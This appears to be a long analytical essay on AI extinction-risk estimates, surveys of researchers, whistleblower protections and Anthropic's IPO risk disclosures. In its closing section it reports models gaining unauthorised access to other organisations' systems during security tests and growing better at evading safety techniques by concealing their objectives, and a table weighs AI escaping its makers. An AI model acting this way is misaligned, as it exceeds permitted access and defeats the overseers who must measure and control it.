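| Eliezer Yudkowsky, author of a book predicting extinction | More than 95% | "Doom" | Not given | Listed in 2026, Shendruk |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Less than 0.01% | "Doom" | Not given | Listed in 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

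Christiano's 46% is an example of a number whose meaning such lists leave out. In an April 2023 blog post, he gave it as the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. The 11% is the closest in meaning to Hubinger's figure, though it is the chance that most people would die, not everyone.

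Low estimates are probably rarer in these lists than among researchers. Someone who thinks the idea is silly has little reason to work out whether his probability is 0.1% or 0.001%. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, for example, has called it "complete nonsense", according to Business Today, but that remark can't be converted into a probability. LeCun's figure is tiny, but he still worries about other risks from AI. He told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington state, that the biggest danger is a few companies or governments controlling the technology, because AI will determine what information people see.

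### Old numbers and new readers

Some of these figures were years old by the time most people heard them. Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Anyone who had taken that estimate into account had no reason to worry more when he called 10% reasonable in September 2026.

Hinton also said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, and that he gave a lower figure because other people thought the risk was smaller. That is a sensible way to form an estimate, but his public number already reflects his colleagues' opinions, so averaging it with their numbers counts those opinions twice.

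Amodei's 10% to 25% estimate dates from 2023, so the new information in his September essay was that he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. Christiano had published much more precise numbers three years earlier, but in September he added that the risk of losing control was meaningful "in the very near term". For Hubinger and Nanda, an earlier estimate of the same outcome over the same period would show whether they had become more worried or whether their existing views had only reached more readers.

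### Why they can't be averaged

The periods alone make a large difference. If the risk is the same every year, and h is the yearly risk, the chance of a catastrophe within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or about 4% over four years. The same 10% spread over the rest of the century is a far smaller risk each year.

| Period to which the 10% applies | Risk per year | Over 4 years | Over 10 years |
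|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.6% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 4.1% | 10% |
| To 2100 (74 years) | 0.14% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

If Nanda meant this century and Hubinger meant this decade, Hubinger's "10%" implies about seven times as much risk over the next ten years as Nanda's.

The constant yearly risk is a simplifying assumption that Hubinger almost certainly doesn't share, because he thinks present models pose little danger and future ones a great deal. If the risk instead doubled every year, a ten-year total of 10% would include only about 0.15% for the first four years and more than 5% for the tenth year alone. So we can't work out what Hubinger thinks about 2030 from what he said about 2036.

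Some estimates also come with conditions. Coxon told the BBC there was a "strong chance" that everyone could die soon if AI companies don't slow down. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* wrote that some optimists are probably assuming governments will restrict the technology. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 30% without restrictions and 2% with them, and thinks restrictions are as likely as not. Her overall estimate is 16%, but she could honestly say 2%, 16% or 30% depending on the question. If she says 2%, a minister could wrongly conclude that restrictions are unnecessary, even though her figure assumes they are in place.

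Even if everyone had answered the same question, the average would depend heavily on how it was calculated. The ordinary average of Irving's 50% and LeCun's 0.01% is about 25%, which is much closer to Irving's view than to LeCun's. Forecasters often average the odds instead, by multiplying them and taking the square root. Irving's odds are 1 to 1 and LeCun's are about 1 to 10,000, which gives 1 to 100, or about 1%. There is no neutral way to choose between 25% and 1%. Also, "more than 10%" and "less than 0.01%" are only bounds, so nobody can average them exactly.

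### What researchers say anonymously

The research group AI Impacts has conducted the longest-running surveys of AI researchers, with four since 2016. It asks respondents how likely it is that progress in AI will end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Disempowerment could mean that people survive but never regain control of their future. Someone who answers 10% may therefore think that extinction has a 2% chance and disempowerment 8%.

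The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the researchers contacted. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered this version of the question, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, when people were already arguing about Coxon. Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. The researchers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They got 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

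The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one popular answer to another when a few people change their answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If about 15 of them had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. The spread is more informative than the median. Hanania reports that the least worried quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and the most worried quarter gave 25% or more.

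The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has asked more precise questions. In its 2022 tournament, 169 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in existential risk had the highest median estimate of any group, at 4.75%. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions.

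The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans by 2030.

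| Survey | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
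| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |

These experts are much less worried than Hubinger. Even with rapid progress, their medians imply a chance of roughly 2% by 2036, assuming constant risk between 2030 and 2050. Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies by the same date at more than 10%. The institute's catastrophe requires only a tenth of people to die, so his estimate for it can't be lower.

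The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the panel's 2025 answers on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81%, and another quarter only 30%. Navier–Stokes is one of those problems, so if the solution OpenAI announced in September holds up, AI solved one 14 years before that date and the experts who thought it unlikely were wrong. Since the panel thinks rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, people who expect slow progress may also be underestimating the risk.

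MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also gives a 10% figure, but for a much milder outcome. In that study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results if nobody did anything further about them. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a bad hurricane can cause losses that large. The researchers warned readers not to combine the 18 probabilities, because the categories overlap.

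### How much to trust the surveys

Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to answer the 2023 survey after reading its questions because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction.

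In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Christiano estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the 40% who gave a risk of at least 10% might represent only about 20% of the field. The same assumption would reduce the 51% in the later survey to about 26%. Even after that large correction, about a quarter of AI researchers would still be giving a very high probability of human extinction or something comparable.

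A harder problem is that the answers depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 the median answer was 5% when AI Impacts asked about the chance of AI causing extinction or disempowerment, but 10% when it asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. The specific outcome can't be more likely than the general one, which includes it. In 2024 respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the surveys are because they misunderstand the method. She may be right about the sampling, but careful sampling can't make respondents' opinions consistent.

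Selection bias can be much worse than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of people who came to a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%. They had chosen to hear about AI risk, which probably explains much of the difference.

In November 2026 researchers put the 2023 question to hundreds of language models and collected 3,220 valid answers. The title of their paper gives the result: *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). This shouldn't make anyone more confident in the 10%, because language models learn from text that people have written, including years of articles about what AI researchers think of this question. AI also gives different answers when the question is worded differently. Harford describes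 a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

### Are insiders more worried in private?

None of these surveys can confirm Coxon's claim that insiders are more worried in private than in public. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey were probably not insiders in his sense. AI Impacts' researchers think the survey under-represents staff at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from. The survey does show that a 10% estimate was fairly ordinary among researchers well before September 2026, so some of Hubinger's colleagues could share his view without being unusual.

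Hinton's two numbers fit Coxon's claim, since the one he gave publicly was lower than his own impression. But he explained the difference openly, and he had already left Google. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of people working on AI risk, suggested that people may give lower estimates when their names are attached. This was one possible, untested explanation for a difference between two sets of answers.

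Coxon also told the BBC that some of his colleagues were considering buying land because they were so scared of the instability that rapid progress might bring. Buying land would be decent evidence of sincere fear, since it costs money and can be done privately, but only considering it is weaker evidence. A person can also want land because he expects riots rather than extinction.

Marks's claim that senior staff are more worried has some indirect support. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects far less progress than the leaders of the top laboratories do. If those leaders share the panel's view that rapid progress is more dangerous, they should be more worried than the average expert. But they also have products to sell, and their predictions of rapid progress may be meant partly for investors.

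A proper test of either claim would require anonymous estimates from staff at each company, sorted by seniority, for a stated outcome and period. Testing Coxon's claim would also require the same people's public estimates, or at least a record of who had declined to give one. No such data seem to be public.

There is also little evidence on whether the events of September changed anyone's mind. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, conducted from 1 to 9 October. About 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. These answers aren't probabilities, and because nobody had asked the same people in August, they can't show whether views changed.

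### How a number changes as people repeat it

Hubinger's post was short and clear, but a CNN story carried by Scripps News wrongly said he put the chance at under 10%. He had written ">10%", and someone apparently misread ">" as "<". A reader of that story could reasonably have thought his estimate was 1%.

More often, reporters shortened the period. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade" in the summary at the top and, correctly, "within the next decade" in the article. Shendruk quotes Hubinger accurately but then restates his estimate as a 10% chance of destruction by 2030. Both may have confused his estimate with Coxon's "by the end of the decade". If the yearly risk is constant, 10% in four years implies 23% in ten, so the mistake more than doubles the ten-year risk. Fortune set Hubinger's figure beside a survey result for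 a different period, which invites a misleading comparison.

Survey results get misreported in similar ways. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also covered disempowerment, and it didn't include the condition "if we keep building it". IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reported the 2023 median of 5% as the mean, but the mean was more than three times as high. Scher's mistake overstates researchers' stated worry about extinction and IFLScience's understates it, so these errors don't all favor one side.

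Many people reported Hubinger correctly, including some of his harshest critics. But when people repeat an estimate, they are much more likely to keep a number like "10%" than conditions like "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time", which are too long for a headline.

### Do insiders know anything special about this risk?

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this more carefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology that they republished in September 2026 with a new introduction.

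Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. There are no past cases to count, and comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution are very weak evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because they understand the physics, but there is no such theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need a better justification than that before imposing burdensome policies on people who disagree.

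They object that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, shares their concern, because most people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment research will assume it is an expert estimate.

The lack of a reliable probability is a good reason not to base a policy on the difference between 5% and 10%, but a much weaker reason to ignore the risk. A government without a reliable probability must still decide whether to act, and doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is small or nothing would help. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't shown that the danger is small, and by their own argument nobody could reliably estimate the probability that it is.

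Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees with Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields in which they imagine the catastrophe happening. Someone who fears that AI will design a lethal virus, for example, may never have worked in a biology laboratory. Marcus also thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, though he found the account plausible overall.

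The best reply is that, unlike outsiders, insiders have seen unreleased models and know which safety methods have worked or failed. Delangue's repairman is a poor guide to the climate, but he is the right person to ask whether the air conditioner is about to catch fire. How much this knowledge helps depends on which part of the argument is in dispute.

| Step in the argument | What insiders may know | Who else would know |
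|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI far beyond human ability within ten years | Unreleased models, and how much AI is speeding up research | Independent testers, forecasters |
| Safety methods fail to control it | Internal test results and failed experiments | Academic safety researchers |
| Nobody else manages to stop it | How models behaved in real break-ins | Security experts, governments |
| It kills everyone, rather than doing lesser harm | Very little | Biologists, specialists in disasters |

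Suppose an insider gives these steps probabilities of 60%, 50%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying them gives about 11%. A sceptic gives 10%, 50%, 10% and 10%, which comes to 0.05%. The insider then shows her what the newest models can do, and she raises her first number to 60%. Her estimate rises sixfold, to 0.3%, but his is still 36 times higher. They now agree about everything he knows best, and nearly all of their remaining disagreement is about defence and survival, where his job gives him little advantage.

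The steps are linked, because an AI system capable enough to escape its makers would also be harder for everyone else to stop. Evidence about the first step should therefore probably raise the sceptic's third number too. The security experts Hall interviewed disagreed about how much. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits said the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and suggested that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne pointed out that ten thousand agents working together have a collective power that defenders haven't faced before, and thought that a sufficiently motivated and clever group of them would eventually find a way in.

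## Ways to lower the cost of speaking

Most people at AI laboratories have never published an estimate of the risk. Some probably would if they had less to lose by it, and there are several ways to arrange that. But when speakers have nothing to lose, their statements are weaker evidence that they mean what they say, so an arrangement that brings in more speakers may also make each of them less convincing.

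### Signing together

A joint letter mainly removes the danger of being the first to speak. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence about extinction. In its introduction, the organisers note that voicing concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult. They wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously.

Signing a letter still puts a person's name on a list, and six of the 13 signers of Right to Warn, the 2024 letter from current and former AI company staff, withheld theirs. Two of the six had already left OpenAI, so resigning evidently hadn't removed every reason for caution. Readers learn from an anonymous signature only that the organisers vouch for one more employee. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter by name, which added credibility but no further inside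 knowledge of OpenAI.

Organisers also have to check the names they publish. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter briefly listed people who had not signed it, including Yann LeCun.

A letter can also become so popular that the few people who haven't signed stand out, and refusing becomes harder than signing. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned. Business Insider later reported that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

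Some experts will sign a statement only if enough others do. An organiser can promise not to publish it until she has a certain number of signatures, much as a crowdfunding site charges backers only once a project reaches its goal. Suppose nine of ten researchers would go public once 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 9 others had, respectively, and the tenth never would. None of them would go first, so if they have to speak one at a time, all ten stay silent.

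An organiser can offer researchers a conditional letter, which is published only if a minimum number of people sign it. A cautious researcher signs only if the minimum guarantees her enough co-signers, so someone who needs three others will sign if the minimum is at least four.

| Minimum number of signatures | Researchers willing to sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | No letter |
| 3 | 2 | No letter |
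| 4 | 4 | Published with 4 names |
| 5 | 5 | Published with 5 names |
| 6 | 6 | Published with 6 names |
| 7 | 7 | Published with 7 names |
| 8 | 7 | No letter |
| 10 | 9 | No letter |

A minimum of three signatures is too low, because only two of the researchers would feel safe signing with two others. Any minimum from four to seven works. If the letter stays open after publication, it ends with seven names under any of these minimums, because the first four signatures are enough for the researcher who needs four others, and so on.

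An organiser who doesn't know the researchers' thresholds can ask each of them privately, then publish the names of the largest group in which everyone has enough co-signers. In this example, that group is the same seven people. But researchers have a reason to exaggerate their thresholds, since having more co-signers is safer. If each of the seven asks for one more co-signer than she needs, no group satisfies all its members and the letter never appears. The researchers also have to trust the organiser not to leak their names if the letter fails.

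Even a successful letter hides how much its signatories disagree. Suppose seven signatories put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 60%, and all sign a text calling it "serious". Readers would see the same text and the same names if all seven had said 1%. The Center for AI Safety's statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, has this problem. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, so someone with that estimate could sign as sincerely as someone who expects disaster.

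Organisers could instead collect each person's estimate and reasons separately and publish them all at once. The filmed testimonies from September 2026 came close to this, since the participants appeared together but each spoke in their own words. But the people who said 1% and 60% stand out again, and they may move their answers closer to the others' or withdraw.

### Holding a statement until another matches it

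*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed a way to handle complaints of sexual harassment. A victim gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, who forwards it to the authorities only if at least one other person accuses the same man, so she never has to rely on her word alone against his. She also doesn't know whether her complaint is the first or the one that triggers the release, so nobody has to knowingly go first.

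The escrow also makes the second complaint better evidence. After a public accusation, a second accuser might copy what she has read or reinterpret her own memories because of it. In an escrow, she doesn't know about the earlier complaint, so unless the two women have colluded, any similarity between their accounts is a strong sign that both are true.

The main drawback of an escrow is that a complaint without a match stays in it. Ayres and Unkovic cite a survey in which only 7% of students who had experienced harassment reported it to a school employee. Suppose each victim has a 7% chance of complaining directly when there is no escrow. Suppose also that with an escrow that requires two complaints, each victim has a 30% chance of using it, but nobody complains directly.

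| Victims of the same man | Chance the authorities hear, direct complaints | Chance the authorities hear, escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 9% |
| 5 | 30% | 47% |

The escrow helps when a harasser has five victims, because the authorities get at least two complaints instead of perhaps only one, but it protects a harasser who has two. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let victims complain directly even after depositing a complaint. They consider escrows most useful where people underreport wrongdoing and more than one person is likely to know of it.

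Nobody had put an allegation escrow into practice when they wrote. Callisto, a nonprofit, began offering one to American college students in 2015. In its early years, it reported that about 15% of people using its matching service had found a match, which suggests that most complaints stayed in the escrow. It also reported that visitors to its site were several times as likely as other victims to report an assault. This doesn't show that the escrow made the difference, because people who visit such a site are probably already thinking about reporting. Callisto later stopped sending matched complaints to the college, and instead puts each victim in touch with a counsellor who explains her options.

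An escrow for risk estimates would be harder to design. Two complaints match if they name the same man, but two researchers may be worried about different systems or different disasters, so the matching rule has to specify an outcome and a period. The release condition can also distort what the public learns. If forty employees deposit estimates, and the intermediary waits for five above 10% and publishes only those, readers will see five alarming numbers and none of the other thirty-five. It would be better to publish every estimate, high or low, once a set number have come in.

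### Asking without names

Anonymous surveys remove the penalty for speaking by withholding respondents' names, and they can reach people who would never speak publicly. But anonymity also removes the evidence of sincerity that comes from accepting a penalty, because a respondent risks no more by putting the danger at 50% than at 1%.

Anonymity is also hard to guarantee in a small laboratory, where an answer sorted by team and seniority may point to one person. A method based on an idea that the statistician Stanley Warner published in 1965 can help. Each employee secretly rolls a die before answering whether she puts the risk above 10%. If she rolls a 1 or a 2, she says "yes" whatever she thinks, and otherwise she tells the truth. A "yes" therefore reveals little about any individual. But if 60% of the staff say "yes", the die accounts for about 33 points of that, and the true share is

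(0.60 − 0.333) / 0.667 ≈ 40%

The method needs more respondents than an ordinary survey, because the die adds chance variation, and they have to trust that it works.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects experts' reasons as well as their estimates. Experts first answer separately. A coordinator then shows them an anonymous summary of everyone's estimates and arguments, and they revise their answers, often several times. An eminent expert can't dominate, because the others don't know which arguments are his, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

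In an early experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody knew the right answer, so we can't tell whether the experts moved towards it or only towards one another.

Experiments on questions with known answers are fairly encouraging. In a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies than the average of people who had answered alone, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equal in two. But many of the participants were students answering factual questions, so these results are weak evidence about forecasts of an unprecedented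 disaster.

Exchanging reasons may not produce agreement about AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend several weeks discussing the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap hardly narrowed, but the discussion presented both groups' views, where a joint letter would have presented only one, and it showed that neither group held its view merely because it had never heard the other's arguments.

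### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws try to reduce the penalty for speaking while leaving the speaker identifiable, at least to whoever investigates. But they mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and Right to Warn objected that many of the risks its signatories feared "are not yet regulated".

California went further in September 2025 with SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the law protects people who tell regulators or their employers about violations of the law or about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to very large financial losses.

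SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the company must update the employee every month on its response and share summaries of the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

California's AI whistleblower law covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who makes models more capable may not be covered, even if she knows a lot about those risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

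SB 53 may give little protection to a public forecast like Evan Hubinger's September post. As head of alignment research he might well be a covered employee, but he posted publicly on X, and the law protects reports to employers and certain authorities. The danger also has to be "specific and substantial", in the wording quoted by CalMatters, and Hubinger gave an opinion about systems that do not exist yet. An employee who told the state attorney general that a particular model had evaded its controls in a particular test would have a much stronger claim.

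European rules protect some public statements, but they too depend on a breach of the law. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who report actual or likely breaches, and from August 2026 the AI Act extends this to breaches of the Act itself. Public statements are usually protected only if a report to the authorities has had no result or the public is in imminent danger. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who thinks her company has ignored the risk of losing control of a model can report a failure to meet that duty without having to prove that a disaster is likely.

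In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would cover current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that reportable violations would include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

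| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the Act | Employer, state attorney general, federal authorities | In force |
| EU directive, with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff | Actual or likely breaches of the Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | In force |
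| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a specific danger | Employer, regulators, Congress | Pending |

None of these laws clearly protects someone who tells the public that there is a 10% chance of human extinction. A joint statement may sometimes be better protected than an individual one, because American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. But that law excludes supervisors, and a company could argue that the risk of extinction is not a working condition.

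Even when an employee has legal protection, the reason she was fired can still be disputed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may keep quiet because they can't tell either. SB 53 addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

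### Paying for information

The SEC, the US financial regulator, also pays whistleblowers. Under a law passed in 2010, after the Madoff scandal, someone whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Informants can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion, including $279 million to one person in 2023.

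Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the programme reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at the companies it newly exposed to such reports. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied a different American law that pays people for exposing fraud against the government. When court rulings increased the financial incentive, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and more of these ended in settlements. This is reasonably good evidence that rewards do not attract only worthless claims.

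A reward, like a book contract, makes it harder to tell whether an informant is sincere. That matters little for fraud, because investigators can check the accounts, but it would matter much more for a forecast, which nobody can check in time. The SEC's whistleblower programme can't pay for forecasts, because a company that takes a risk lawfully owes no penalty to fund an award. But an AI researcher might qualify by showing that her company had misled investors about its safety tests. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements with its staff discouraged such reports and made employees give up their right to an award.

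### Warnings to investors

Securities law can also make a company liable for staying silent. Before selling shares to the public, the company has to tell investors about the main risks. If it leaves out something important, buyers who lose money can sue, usually without having to prove that it meant to mislead them.

In the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The same phrase had appeared in an earlier draft, which the Los Angeles Times described in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The company added that people had raised such concerns "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

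Mills (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But length is a poor measure of worry, because companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors can't tell from the sentence about existential risk whether Anthropic's executives put the chance at 10% or 0.01% if its lawyers would have included that sentence either way.

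The wording supports this suspicion. None of the passages reporters quoted includes a probability, although *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) mentions that Dario Amodei has given one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought it was downplaying the danger quite a lot. A company can truthfully report that people have raised concerns without revealing whether it shares them.

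Some other disclosures are much more informative because they are specific and could be disproved. Mills reports that Anthropic said four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Nolan, the company also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Confidentiality agreements might have prevented employees who had seen evidence of this from publishing it themselves.

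Investors were not put off. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced its shares at $83, above the intended range of $70 to $78. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they closed 17% higher the next day. We can infer almost nothing from the price about how likely buyers thought extinction was. Someone who believes AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has no reason to discount Anthropic's shares for that risk more than other companies' shares, since extinction would make them all worthless and leave no one to bear the loss. Buyers do have a reason to care about smaller disasters that would lead to lawsuits or a ban.

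The prospectus may still make it easier for employees to speak. Anyone at Anthropic who mentions existential risk can now cite a legal document in which the company says that people inside it share the concern. Before an offering, however, securities law can discourage employees from speaking. Lawyers usually tell staff to avoid public comments about the company because regulators might treat such comments as improper promotion of the shares.

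Later filings could reveal more than the first. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared American companies' regular reports year to year and found that companies that changed the wording tended to have worse returns afterwards. Companies usually copy most of the previous text, so an edit suggests that someone had a reason to make it. If Anthropic later deletes the words "within our organization" or adds a probability, that change will be better evidence of what it believes than the original text of 69,800 words.
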